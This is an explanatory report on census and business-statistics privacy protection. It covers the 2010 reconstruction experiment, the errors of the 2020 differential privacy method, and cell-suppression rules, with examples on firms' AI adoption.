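The rebuilt records have no names, so the bureau used files it had bought from marketing-data companies, which listed names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. It converted each address to a census block, then linked each rebuilt record in turn to the first unused person in the commercial files with the same block, sex and age. Each link is a "putative" re-identification, in which the attacker believes they have learned a named person's race and ethnicity. The bureau confirmed a link if the same person's census response agreed on all the characteristics.

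The widely quoted figure of 52 million people comes from the first version of this experiment, which the bureau made public in February 2019. Abowd (2021), the bureau's chief scientist, described the experiment to a federal court in *Declaration of John M. Abowd*. The figure counts the people, 17 percent of the population, whom the simulated attacker correctly identified by name, block, sex, race and ethnicity, and by age to within a year. The attacker would have claimed 138 million matches, so 62 percent of the claims would have been wrong, and the attacker could not have told which without further checking.

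The 2023 paper repeated the exercise with more tables, one fewer commercial supplier and ages in groups. Both versions also used a much better outside file, with names, blocks, sexes and ages taken from the census responses themselves. The last two rows of the table give the results when the attacker ignores the rebuilt records and assumes everyone has the most common race and ethnicity on their block.

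| Source of race and ethnicity | Outside file | Claimed matches (millions) | Confirmed (millions) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records, first version | Commercial | 137.7 | 52.0 | 38% |
| Rebuilt records, first version | Census quality | 238.2 | 179.0 | 75% |
| Rebuilt records, 2023 paper | Commercial | 166.1 | 68.5 | 41% |
| Rebuilt records, 2023 paper | Census quality | 267.8 | 208.5 | 78% |
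| Majority guess, 2023 paper | Commercial | 166.1 | 76.3 | 46% |
| Majority guess, 2023 paper | Census quality | 267.8 | 205.1 | 77% |

The poor quality of the commercial files explains many of the errors. Only 37 percent of their usable records agreed with the census on the person, block, sex and age group. Even if the bureau had published every confidential response, an attacker with those files would have been right only 49 percent of the time.

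The majority guess is a bigger problem for the headline figure because, with commercial data, it produced about 8 million more confirmed identifications than the rebuilt records did. A total of 52 or 68 million therefore doesn't measure how much the detailed tables revealed.

### Whether guessing does as well

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had made this objection before the bureau published any comparison with guessing. They filled 10,000 imaginary blocks with random people drawn from the national distribution of age and sex. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone on a block 52.6 percent of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8 percent of people, so about 41 percent of random records should match on age, sex, race and ethnicity, compared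 with the 46.5 percent the bureau had reported for its reconstruction. They also found that the bureau's match rate was about three times as high on large blocks as on small ones, which is what chance would produce.

Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation somewhat overstates how well guessing works. It counted each random combination of age and sex as a match if anyone on the block fitted it, so one 30-year-old man could match any number of guesses. The bureau's method let each real person match only once. But the majority guess in the table above follows the bureau's rule and still does about as well as the attack, so Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the national totals.

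On blocks with fewer than ten people, however, their simulation guessed age and sex correctly in only 2.6 percent of cases, while the bureau's reconstruction got all the characteristics right in just over 20 percent. Abowd (2021) replied with results by block size in *Supplemental Declaration of John M. Abowd*. With commercial data, the attacker's claimed matches were correct 72 percent of the time on blocks with fewer than ten people, 54 percent on blocks of 10 to 49, and 21 percent on blocks of 1,000 or more. Of the 52 million confirmed matches, 1.4 million were on blocks with fewer than ten people and 13.5 million were on blocks of 10 to 49.

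That reply is incomplete, because small blocks are often uniform and the majority guess can do well there too. The 2023 paper has a stronger reply, based on people who differ from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, who are the only person of their sex and age group there, and whose block has only one solution. With commercial data, claims based on the rebuilt records were right 95.4 percent of the time for this group, compared with 3.3 percent for the majority guess and 20.9 percent for guessing in proportion to the block's racial mix. The attack can be this accurate only because these people's own responses went into the tables.

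The paper's abstract gives a figure of 3.4 million, which counts everyone in this group. With outside data of census quality, the attacker would make claims about 2.4 million of them and be right about 2.3 million. Swapping kept most of the rest from being matched. With the commercial files of 2010, the attacker would be right about 560,000. The figures of 2.3 million and 560,000 are better estimates than 52 million of how many people the tables clearly exposed, but they are low because the attack used a fraction of the tables and the group is narrowly defined. Among the 23.8 million people who differed from the majority on blocks of fewer than 100 people, the attacker's claims were right more than half the time.

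Ruggles later argued that a private investigator who found most of the rebuilt data to be wrong would give up. That would be reasonable if the errors were scattered at random, but an attacker can calculate which blocks have only one solution and ignore the others. Ruggles and Van Riper make a better argument, that few people would go to this much trouble to learn age, sex and race, which are often available from voter registrations and other public sources. Abowd and colleagues answer that race is only an example, and that the same method could reveal whether a couple is same-sex, a child is adopted or a household exceeds its lease's occupancy limit, though they did not carry out those reconstructions.

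### Later tests

The 2023 paper also tested stronger protection on the 2010 data. Raising the swapping rate from 5 to 50 percent of households cut exact matches between the rebuilt records and the real ones from 47 to 33 percent, so the matches were not all luck. Ruggles and Van Riper had suggested that most were, because swapping half of all households had barely changed the match rate in another experiment. Even at the 50 percent rate, the attacker was still right at least 76 percent of the time for the most exposed group. The differentially private method that the bureau adopted for 2020 cut this to 22 percent, about as good as guessing in proportion to the block's racial mix.

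In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022), Dick, Dwork and colleagues, working outside the bureau, ranked reconstructed records by how likely each was to be real. Their reconstruction did better than an attacker who knows the characteristics of the wider population but hasn't seen the local tables. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) counters that the rare records this method produces, which could single somebody out, almost never correspond to real people. This weakens the case that ranking alone endangers unusual people. The criticism doesn't affect the 95 percent result, which covers only blocks where the software has ruled out every alternative.

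All of these experiments are simulations, and confirmed cases of real harm are hard to count. According to Jarmin and colleagues, the bureau's policy is generally not to confirm whether a suspected breach was real, and an attacker exploiting one has no reason to report it. However, Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher outside the bureau, identified vulnerabilities in one of its household surveys, which led the bureau to add more noise and to delay reporting respondents' major life events.

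### Three ways to define a disclosure

Both sides accept much the same numbers from 2010 but disagree about whether those numbers show a breach, partly because they measure disclosure differently. Jarmin and colleagues compare three approaches. Absolute risk is how sure an outsider can be about a respondent after seeing the tables. A prior-to-posterior comparison measures how much the tables changed the outsider's beliefs about the respondent. The counterfactual comparison behind differential privacy compares what the outsider learns from the tables with what they would have learned if the tables had been made without that respondent's record.

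Suppose a county has 20 warehouses, of which 19 use AI. One table gives that count, and another shows that the only warehouse opened since 2020 is the one that does not use AI. A rival who starts from the national rate thinks any given warehouse has a 20 percent chance of using AI.

| Rival's confidence in the true answer | One of the 19 AI users | The one non-user |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 20% | 80% |
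| After publication | 100% | 100% |
| If the tables had left this warehouse out | Close to 100% | Close to 0% |

Absolute risk is the same for every warehouse. A prior-to-posterior comparison suggests that the AI users lost the most privacy, because the rival's confidence about them rose by 80 points. On the counterfactual view, only the non-user lost much, because the rival would have guessed that each of the others uses AI even if that warehouse had never answered.

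Jarmin and colleagues judge the three approaches against several requirements. A good measure should, for example, work for any kind of data product, treat near-perfect reconstruction as a high risk, and not count general facts about a population as a breach. They conclude that no measure can meet every requirement, that the counterfactual comparison meets the most, and that absolute risk meets the fewest. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, 96.7 percent of residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white, so absolute risk is high there even for someone who never answered the census.

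Francis (2022) makes a similar point against the bureau in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, calling the majority guess a "non-attack" because the census is supposed to reveal the majority race of a block. The bureau and Francis therefore agree that such guesses are harmless, and by that standard many of the 52 million should not count as victims. People who differ from their neighbours still count, because the tables did expose them.

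The counterfactual comparison fits Title 13 fairly well, since the law protects the information that a respondent supplied. It is harder to apply to small, uniform groups. Jarmin and colleagues call the earlier example of ten people who all have cancer a breach, but leaving one person out would barely change what a reader concludes about that person. An agency that adopts the comparison would still have to decide how large a group must be before a fact about it counts as general.

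### What carries over to businesses

None of these experiments used data on AI, but guessing would succeed about as often there. Since 19.8 percent of businesses use AI, an attacker who assumes that none do will be right for about 80 percent of them, close to the 78 percent for race. An agency that tested its AI tables by counting correct guesses would learn very little. It should test businesses that differ from their neighbours, such as the first adopter in a county, which are also the ones researchers most want to find. It should then compare the attacker's success on those businesses with the success of guessing.

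Matching names to records would probably be easier than it was for households. The commercial files failed mostly because their records of who lived where didn't match the census, which is less of a problem for warehouses at known addresses. The attacker's situation would be closer to the one in the census-quality rows of the table above.

Only about one in ten businesses invited to take part in BTOS reply, which gives it a protection the census lacked. A rival who reconstructed a record could not be sure which business it described, even if only one respondent matched it. County Business Patterns lacks this protection because it covers nearly every employer, but it contains no data on AI. Linking the two kinds of source would help researchers, but it would also make re-identification easier because each AI answer would come with an exact headcount, industry and county.

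Business tables add a danger that counts of people do not have, because an attacker can do a lot of damage with just a narrow range for a competitor's headcount. In the warehouse county, suppose one table gives total employment of 420 and another counts the warehouses by size: one with 250 to 499 workers, one with 50 to 99 and one with 20 to 49. The largest must then have between 272 and 350 workers. The owner of the 60-person warehouse can narrow that to between 311 and 340, and the true figure is 320. Linear programming finds such ranges across thousands of linked cells by calculating the highest and lowest value each hidden number could take. Abowd cites a successful attack outside the census, by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim on the commercial privacy product Diffix, that used the same kind of linear programming as the bureau.

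AI tools could make attacks like these cheaper, although the 2010 experiment suggests that attackers would save less on the mathematics than on the outside data. Abowd and colleagues say that someone who knew the tables needed only modest skills to handle the equations and software. A better outside file raised the share of correct claims from 41 to 78 percent. For businesses, much of that file would consist of scattered text, such as job advertisements, suppliers' announcements and local news about new machinery, which language models can read and sort far more cheaply than people can. Abowd describes publication as "release and forget", because an agency has to choose its protection before it knows what tools and data later attackers will have.

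## How far the 2020 Census counts were changed by privacy protection

For the 2020 census, the bureau replaced swapping with a differentially private method called the TopDown algorithm. It protected the most exposed people much better than swapping had, but it added noise to every population count except a few the bureau chose to publish exactly. The bureau also ran the algorithm on the 2010 census, so researchers can measure how much it changed the figures. These measurements are unusually detailed evidence of how differential privacy affects small cells.

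### How the TopDown algorithm works

Every census block lies in one block group, every block group in one tract, every tract in one county and every county in one state. The Census Bureau works through this hierarchy twice, once to add noise and once to adjust the noisy results.

In the first stage, the bureau counts the residents of every area at every geographic level in several ways. The simplest count is total population, and the most detailed divides residents into 2,016 types by race, Hispanic ethnicity, voting age and kind of residence. The bureau then adds a random whole number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to each count. At this point some counts are negative, and county counts don't add up to state counts.

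In the second stage, optimisation software looks for the non-negative national figures closest to the noisy ones and rounds them to whole numbers. It does the same for the states, whose figures must add up to the national ones, and continues down to the blocks. As *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains, each level's finished table constrains the next. The result is a file of artificial records, one per resident, from which the bureau makes its tables.

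Abowd and colleagues show why it helps to add noise at every level, even though a county is just the sum of its blocks. Suppose the bureau used its whole budget on the 5.9 million blocks that might have residents, and the noise in each block had a standard deviation of one person. The standard deviation of the noise in the national total would then be about 2,400. If the bureau divided the same budget equally among the six levels, the standard deviation would be about 2.4 at every level, which is 2.4 times as much for each block but about 1,000 times less for the national total.

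### What stayed exact, and how the bureau divided its budget

The bureau published three kinds of figure without noise:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block, but not how many were occupied or how many people lived in them
- the number and type of occupied "group quarters" in each block, such as prisons, nursing homes and dormitories, but not the number of residents

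The 2020 Census kept state populations exact because they decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. It also kept exact the number of housing units and group quarters in each block, which the bureau already shares with local governments when they help check its address list. Swapping, the method used in 2010, had kept many more counts exact, including the total and voting-age population of every block. In 2017 the bureau planned to keep these counts exact again, but a year later it proposed dropping most of them because they made it harder to add noise. Privacy errors in the total populations of towns and counties were therefore new in 2020.

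The first detailed release was the set of tables that states use to draw electoral districts. Its budget was a ρ of 2.63, of which 2.56 went to tables about people and 0.07 to housing. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) gives the equivalent ε as 19.61. The first trial version, in October 2019, had an ε of 6, and the bureau raised it as users found large errors in successive versions. According to the National Academies, the combined ε reached 53 when the bureau released tables on age, sex and household type in 2023. The bureau never set a total for all its 2020 products.

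Taken literally, an ε of 19.61 would let one person's record make some result more than 300 million times as likely. The real protection is probably stronger. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) argues that the bureau's formulas overstate the privacy loss, and that the bureau therefore added more noise than its stated budget required.

The bureau chose the budget so that, in areas with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population would be within 5 percentage points of its true share at least 95 percent of the time. In April 2021, the smallest budget that met this target gave half of the total to blocks. After comments from users, the bureau more than doubled the budget and moved most of the blocks' share to other levels. The table shows both versions of the budget for the tables about people. Its last column gives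 the average size of the error in total population, in people, when the bureau ran the final version on 2010 data.

| Level | Share of budget, April 2021 | Share of budget, final | Average error in total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 5% | 3% | 0 |
| State | 15% | 35% | 0 |
| County | 8% | 11% | 1.8 |
| Tract | 5% | 17% | 1.9 |
| Block group | 17% | 31% | 16.0 |
| Block | 51% | 4% | 4.9 |

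Block groups have the largest errors even though they received almost a third of the privacy-loss budget. The bureau regrouped blocks within the algorithm to line up better with towns and tribal areas, and it measured those custom groups instead of the standard ones it publishes. To calculate a figure for a standard block group, it has to add pieces of several custom groups, each with its own error. An area's error therefore depends on both its size and whether the bureau measured it directly.

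### Errors by size of place

From October 2019, the bureau published "demonstration files" of 2010 census data protected by successive versions of the new method, which users could compare with the original 2010 tables. This comparison gives the exact error for total population, because swapping had not changed those counts, but it is less reliable for race, because the original race counts already contained errors from swapping.

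Abowd and colleagues used the confidential records to calculate errors for blocks of different sizes with the final settings.

| Residents in the block | Average size of error | Median error | Range containing 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | +2 | 0 to +11 |
| 1–9 | 3.3 | +1 | −5 to +12 |
| 10–99 | 4.8 | 0 | −12 to +13 |
| 100–999 | 9.2 | −5 | −30 to +13 |
| 1,000 or more | 27.1 | −26 | −71 to +7 |

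The algorithm added people to the smallest blocks and removed them from the largest, a bias that comes from forbidding negative counts. In the test, it added an average of 2.7 people to each of the 191,175 blocks that had housing but no residents, or about half a million people in total. Relative errors were smaller in large blocks, since an error of 27 is less than 3 percent of a block of 1,000, while an error of 3.3 is two-thirds of a block of five.

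County totals show no such pattern. The average error was 1.3 people in counties with up to 1,000 residents and 2.0 in counties with more than a million, because the Census Bureau measured each county total separately, using a large share of the privacy-loss budget. The total for a county of 500 people would typically be off by about 0.3 percent.

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, made the first independent estimate of the errors relative to the confidential records. They used two runs of TopDown on the 2010 data and the noisy measurements from one of them, which the bureau had released in April 2023. Because the noise in those measurements averages zero, the average gap between them and the finished counts is an estimate of the bias. They found the same tendency in total population: small blocks,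 block groups and voting districts gained two or three people, and large ones lost them.

They also found that the errors are only partly random. An area that gained people in one run tended to gain them in the other. The correlation between the two runs' errors in total population was 0.62 for block groups and 0.57 for towns and cities, but almost zero for tracts. A researcher who averages figures for many towns can't assume all the errors will cancel out.

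### Small groups, voting districts and death rates

A county's total population can be nearly exact while the counts of groups within it are much less accurate. Abowd and colleagues found that the average county's total was off by 1.8 people, but its Hispanic and non-Hispanic counts were each off by about 10. At block level, Kenny and colleagues found that a racial group's count was typically off by about three people. Half of all inhabited blocks have 23 residents or fewer, so the error can be larger than the group.

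The bureau reported that the final version beat its target for redistricting data, meeting the 5-point standard for towns with as few as 200 to 249 people and block groups with 450 to 499. It also judged the data reliable for all 73 example districting plans supplied by the Justice Department. The bureau was assessing its own algorithm, however, and measured accuracy against the swapped 2010 tables. Kenny and colleagues found that racially mixed voting districts and block groups, where 30 to 70 percent of residents were not white, were undercounted by one to three people on average.

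Small errors can still matter in voting-rights cases, where experts estimate how each racial group votes by comparing precincts' racial makeup with their election results. *Census TopDown* (2022) tested ToyDown, a simplified version of the algorithm, mainly on reconstructed 2010 data for Texas. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues, 2025) reports that this earlier work found a bias in such estimates, and that swapping, the method used in 2010, biases them in the opposite direction. If so, a comparison of racial voting patterns between 2010 and 2020 could show a change caused by the switch in method.

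Death rates are sensitive to noise in census counts because the count is the denominator. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* compared the number of deaths before age 65 in each census tract of Massachusetts and Georgia with the number expected from the tract's population. If noise raised a tract's count of Black residents from 20 to 24, the expected number of deaths in that group would rise by 20 percent, and the tract would look healthier than it was.

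*Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* gives two examples of the effect on death rates. In McCulloch County, Texas, the rate for Black residents was 24 percent lower with the older census method than with differential privacy. In Clarke County, Virginia, the rate for Hispanic residents was 21 percent higher with the older method. Rates for white residents in both counties barely changed, so the noise distorted comparisons between groups. The figures seem to predate the final settings, which had over three times the ε of the first trial version, so the errors in the published data are probably smaller.

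### Compared with undercounting and with swapping

Even without privacy protection, a census misses some people, counts others twice and puts some households in the wrong place. Bureau researchers simulated these errors for the 2010 Census, and Abowd and colleagues compared them with the errors from TopDown. The table gives the average size of each type of error in total population counts.

| Source of error | Per block | Per county |
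|---|---|---|
| TopDown | 4.8 | 1.75 |
| Swapping | 0 | 0 |
| Chance differences if the bureau repeated the same census | 1.5 | 117 |
| Undercounting and overcounting | 5.4 | 964 |

For counties, the privacy error is trivial compared with the other errors, because counting mistakes build up as population grows, while the bureau controlled the privacy error at each geographic level. For blocks, privacy error and counting mistakes are about equal, and Kenny and colleagues calculate that TopDown raised the variance of block populations by about 75 percent. In blocks with fewer than ten people, counting mistakes averaged 0.4 people, while errors from TopDown averaged 3.3.

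Swapping appears error-free in this table because it did not change total populations, but it did change the racial makeup of places. Kenny and colleagues found that its errors in race counts were roughly as large as TopDown's. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to overcount white residents and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian residents, while TopDown had a smaller bias.

The Census Bureau has never published its swapping program, so Ballesteros and colleagues built one from court documents, official papers and conversations with staff, and ran it on artificial 2010 households in five states. When they swapped 2 to 10 percent of households, which they consider realistic, block-level race counts varied less than under TopDown. In some states, no swapping rate produced as much variation as TopDown. This suggests that swapping was more accurate for blocks than Kenny and colleagues'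 estimates imply, although the result depends on guesses about a secret method.

Ballesteros and colleagues also tested an earlier finding by Mueller and Santos-Lozada that TopDown can cause large errors in rural areas, and found that swapping causes them too. Some of the error that users blamed on differential privacy had probably been in the census since 1990, but nobody outside the bureau could see it.

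### Whether the data were usable

Figures that made no sense are a stronger argument against the 2020 method than its average error. The bureau protected the data on people and homes separately, so the tables showed blocks where people lived but every home was vacant, blocks with occupied homes and no people, and places with less than one person per household. Protecting the two together would have required more noise, because one household can change a joint count of people and homes by as many people as it contains. Some companies now sell versions of the data with the anomalies smoothed out.

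Users also got less detail and waited longer for it. A National Academies panel counted 73 block-level tables in the main 2010 file of population and housing characteristics, but only 36 in its 2020 equivalent. The 2020 file came out in May 2023, more than three years after the census, while the 2010 version took less than a year and a half. The panel blamed the delay mainly on the bureau's late decision to adopt an untested method without a backup plan. Noise also distorted statistics on the quality of the census. For each tract, the bureau published the shares of follow-up cases that it resolved through a household member, through someone else or from government records. The three shares should add up to about 100 percent, but after the bureau added noise at an ε of 3, their sums varied widely.

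These losses fell hardest on the many American towns, villages and reservations that depend on the census because they are too small to get useful figures from sample surveys. If the panel was right to doubt how much protection such a high ε provides, users gave up detail for little protection. But the panel did not have the bureau's full re-identification results, which make that doubt look weaker.

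Defenders of TopDown can reply that the data work well for counties, tracts and electoral districts, and that users can now measure the errors. The bureau published its code, its settings and the noisy measurements, but it released no error figures for the swapping it used in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Kenny and colleagues could estimate the errors that swapping caused in race counts only because they could compare those counts with TopDown's noisy measurements.

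Few users, however, can do such calculations. The noisy measurements of a block's population are off by an average of 39 people, compared with 4.9 in the finished tables, so they are useful mainly to researchers who can model the noise. The National Academies found that the bureau's practical advice in 2021 was essentially to add blocks together and look at the 2010 demonstration file. In 2023 the bureau was still working on margins of error.

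Better processing could have avoided part of the loss of accuracy. *Denoising the US Census* (2026) describes BlueDown, an alternative second stage that combines the same noisy measurements more efficiently. In a test that treated the published 2020 records as the truth and added new noise to them ten times at the bureau's own settings, BlueDown was more accurate at every level from states to blocks, with the largest gains for counties and tracts. The critics are therefore right that the 2020 data were worse than they had to be, but that is a weaker argument against differential privacy itself.

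Other countries accepted less detail or a different kind of protection. The National Academies report that the UK's statistics office tried a top-down method on mortality data and found that adding noise to small counts and zeros caused significant bias. For its 2021 census, the UK combined swapping and suppression with the "cell key" method. This method gives every record a fixed random number and uses the sum of those numbers in a cell to look up how much noise to add, so the same group of people gets the same noise in every table. The UK also publishes no census data for areas of fewer than 100 people, a limit that would exclude some American local governments.

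### Applying the method to AI data

The census tries to count everyone, so privacy noise can be the largest error in a small cell. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey also has sampling error. Suppose the bureau counted the AI users among a cell's respondents and added noise with a standard deviation of 2.2, which its 2020 settings imply for county totals. The table shows how far the estimated rate would typically be from the truth if 20 percent of businesses use AI.

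| Respondents in the cell | Sampling error alone | Sampling error and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

In a cell of 100 or more respondents, the noise would hardly matter. In a cell of 25, even without the noise, the sampling error would be 8 percentage points, too large to detect most year-to-year changes. Survey weights would make the noise matter more, because a respondent who represents 60 businesses can change the published estimate by 60. AI users may be more or less likely to respond than others, and the resulting bias could matter more than the noise or the sampling error, just as undercounting causes much larger errors in county populations than privacy protection does.

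The top-down structure suits people better than firms. Every resident belongs to one block, but a company may operate in several states, and the survey leaves such companies out of every state's figures. The state figures therefore don't add up to the national total, so the algorithm's second stage would have no consistent totals to match. A full list of establishments would fit the hierarchy because each establishment, such as a warehouse, is in one county.

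Researchers who study AI and jobs together could find contradictions like the impossible households. If an agency protected a table of AI users separately from a table of employment, the two tables together could show a county with three AI-using warehouses and no warehouse workers. A joint table would avoid such contradictions, but the agency would have to add enough noise to hide the largest warehouse's workforce instead of the largest household.

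An agency publishing data on AI use would also find it harder to choose its settings. The bureau tuned TopDown on 2010 data because tuning on the 2020 records would have leaked information about them. The agency could likewise tune on an earlier round of its survey, but AI adoption is moving quickly. An earlier round may have no AI users in the industries and places where they are now appearing, so it would be a poor test of accuracy there.

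## What suppression and noise do to business statistics

Statistical agencies were protecting business tables long before anyone defined differential privacy. They can withhold cells that fail a numerical test, or multiply each establishment's figures by a secret factor before adding them up. Withholding cells left more than half of the most detailed US county employment figures blank for decades, and researchers have measured how filling the blanks with estimates affects their results.

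### Three tests for a risky cell

The simplest test is a minimum number of respondents per cell. According to *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a guide written by a committee of US statistical agencies in 1994 and later revised, some agencies require three and others five. But this test ignores the respondents' size, so a minimum of three would not protect the automated warehouse.

Under the dominance rule, also called the (n, k) rule, an agency withholds a cell if its n largest contributors account for more than k percent of the cell's total. Many agencies set n at 1 or 2.

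The p-percent rule tests how closely a rival could estimate the largest contributor's figure. The agency withholds the cell if

total − largest − second largest < p percent of the largest

Suppose three firms in a county spend $800,000, $150,000 and $30,000 on AI, and p is 10. The third firm's $30,000 is all that remains of the $980,000 total after subtracting the two largest. That is less than 10 percent of the largest firm's spending, which is $80,000, so the agency withholds the cell. If it published the total, the second firm could subtract its own $150,000 and conclude that the first spends at most $830,000, less than 4 percent above the true figure.

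The rule assumes that the second firm knows the third's spending only to within 100 percent, that is, between 0 and 60. Its estimate of the largest firm's spending can then be wrong by at most 30, the size of the remainder. The agency needs to check only the second-largest firm because that firm can make the closest estimate, and a cell that protects the largest contributor protects the smaller ones too, as the guide's chapter *Methods for Tabular Data* explains. If the agency fears that several firms might pool their figures, it subtracts all of those figures before doing the test.

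The next table applies the tests to four cells. The dominance columns use a k of 85 percent.

| Contributors | At least three contributors | Largest has over 85% | Two largest have over 85% | p-percent rule, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800, 150 and 30 | Publish | Publish (82%) | Withhold (97%) | Withhold (30 is below 80) |
| 450, 450 and 100 | Publish | Publish (45%) | Withhold (90%) | Publish (100 is above 45) |
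| 320, 60 and 40 | Publish | Publish (76%) | Withhold (90%) | Publish (40 is above 32) |
| 500 and 400 | Withhold | Publish (56%) | Withhold (100%) | Withhold (0 is below 50) |

A dominance rule based on one firm allows the first cell to be published, even though the second firm can estimate the first firm's spending very closely. A rule based on two firms withholds both cells, although in the second cell each large firm's best guess about the other could be off by up to 22 percent. This is one reason the guide prefers the p-percent rule. Ireland's statistics office also lists all three tests in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen).

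The third row is the warehouse county after automation, and its employment total of 420 passes the p-percent rule. But the owner of the 60-person warehouse, who knew that the smallest had between 35 and 45 workers, could still use that total to closely estimate the automated warehouse's headcount. A variant called the pq rule accounts for such knowledge. The agency assumes that rivals already know one another's figures to within q percent, and it withholds the cell if q percent of the remainder is less than p percent of the largest figure. With q at 12.5, those amounts are 5 and 32, so the agency withholds the cell. Rivals can often see roughly how many people a warehouse employs but know little about its AI budget, so headcounts may need a stricter test than AI spending does.

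In a count, each business contributes 1, so the p-percent rule requires only that there be at least three contributors. The guide says agencies generally don't treat counts of establishments as sensitive, because so much about an establishment is public. This reasoning doesn't cover counts of AI users. A table showing that all three of a county's warehouses use AI would pass the test but still reveal that each one uses it.

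Agencies may publish which rule they use but should keep the values of p and k secret. Suppose an agency hides a total of 100 and ensures that nobody can estimate it to within less than 20 percent. A reader who works out from the rest of the table that the total lies between 80 and 120, and who knows the margin is 20 percent, can deduce that the total is 100. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check whether an agency has set its test too strictly.

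### Hiding safe cells to protect a risky one

If the agency publishes row and column totals, withholding the risky cell is not enough. Suppose it publishes AI spending by county and industry, and the 980 in the example is the figure for warehousing in Ash County. D marks the withheld cells, with their true values in brackets.

| County | Warehousing | Retail | Health care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
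| Ash | D (980) | D (1,400) | 2,100 | 4,480 |
| Birch | D (1,250) | D (900) | 1,700 | 3,850 |
| Cedar | 2,300 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 6,300 |
| Total | 4,530 | 3,900 | 6,200 | 14,630 |

If only Ash's warehousing figure of 980 were missing, anyone could recover it by subtracting Ash's other two industries from its total. The agency therefore also hides Ash's retail figure. Readers could still work out the 980 from the warehousing column, so the agency hides Birch's warehousing figure too. It must then hide Birch's retail figure, because otherwise readers could recover Ash's retail figure from the retail column and Birch's warehousing figure from Birch's row. The agency has withheld three safe cells, totalling 3,550, to protect one of 980. Readers can work out only that Ash's warehousing figure lies between 80 and 2,230.

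More detailed tables lose more data to suppression. If the agency also broke down spending by business size and published all the totals, protecting each risky cell would require suppressing at least seven safe cells instead of three.

Choosing which cells to hide by eye is unreliable. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* gives an invented table of 16 cells, six of them risky to publish. One pattern hides nine cells, with at least two in every affected row and column, but a reader can still recover a hidden figure exactly by adding two rows and subtracting two columns. A second pattern also hides nine cells and is safe, but leaves only seven visible.

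Agencies use linear programming to choose which cells to hide to protect confidential data. The software usually minimises the sum of the hidden values, so it tends to hide many small cells instead of a few large ones. It also handles risky cells one at a time, which makes it hide more than necessary. Hiding small cells is a problem for AI data because new adoption in a small county or narrow industry would show up there.

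The agency must also keep track of everything it has already published. If a researcher later asks for AI spending by age of business, the new table must not reveal the figure hidden in the old one, and the agency can't protect that figure by hiding cells that are already public. *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data* (Evans, Zayatz and Slanta, 1998), written at the Census Bureau, calls this record-keeping "a programming nightmare". The same firm may also contribute to several cells. If the firm that spends 800 on warehousing also runs most of Ash's shops, the published total could expose the whole company even though each cell is hidden.

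Some agencies avoid suppressing a sensitive cell by asking respondents for written permission to publish it, which works best when only a few cells are involved. If Ash's three firms agreed, the agency could publish all nine cells. Firms that advertise their use of AI might well agree, though a firm that had cut jobs might not.

Another option, controlled tabular adjustment, replaces the risky figure with a safe one and slightly changes other cells so that the table still adds up. In Ash, publishing 1,030 instead of 980 would be enough, because the second firm would then get 880 by subtraction, 10 percent above the true figure. The table would keep all nine cells, but some would be wrong by a few percent.

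### Half the county data missing, and what filling the gaps achieved

According to the Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology*, the bureau protected the series by cell suppression until the 2006 data, using the p-percent or dominance rule. It replaced each withheld employment figure with a range, such as 20 to 99 or 250 to 499.

Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, found that two out of every three employment figures were missing, and more than that in rural areas. Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, found that 55 to 70 percent of cells were suppressed each year from 1975 to 2016 for the most detailed industries available in each county. In most years, the upper limits of the employment ranges added up to 20 to 40 million more workers than the lower limits. For comparison,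 the national total for 2010 was 112 million.

Other business data have similar gaps. When Webb and colleagues studied the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still protected it by suppression, and about 60 percent of its roughly 3.6 million statistics were missing.

Researchers can narrow the ranges because industry figures must add up to sector totals, and county figures to state totals. In 2010, Autauga County, Alabama, had 33 workers in forestry, fishing and agricultural support, 27 of them in forestry and logging. The only other industry in that group was support services, for which the bureau gave a range of 0 to 19. That industry must have had about 6 workers, or between 4.7 and 7.3 after allowing for the noise in the published figures.

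Eckert and colleagues did this for the whole country at once. Their program estimated employment for between 5 and 7 million combinations of place and industry, keeping each estimate as close as possible to the middle of its range while making every total add up. Many estimates fell exactly in the middle, and the paper warns that they are not guaranteed to match the true figures.

The estimates agree closely with WholeData, a dataset that uses Isserman and Westervelt's method. At county level, their correlation was about 96 percent for the years up to 2002 and above 99.5 percent afterwards. But this is weak evidence of accuracy, because both are built from the same published totals and ranges and could contain the same errors.

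Carpenter, Van Sandt and Loveridge (2022), in *Measurement error in US regional economic data*, provided a better test by comparing filled-in datasets with the government's unsuppressed records. With relatively broad categories, the filled-in data shrank estimated effects towards zero by about 31 percent in comparisons at a single point in time, so a researcher would typically estimate a true effect of 10 jobs as about 7. In data that followed places over time, estimated effects shrank by 50 percent. Estimates from more detailed categories were generally unreliable.

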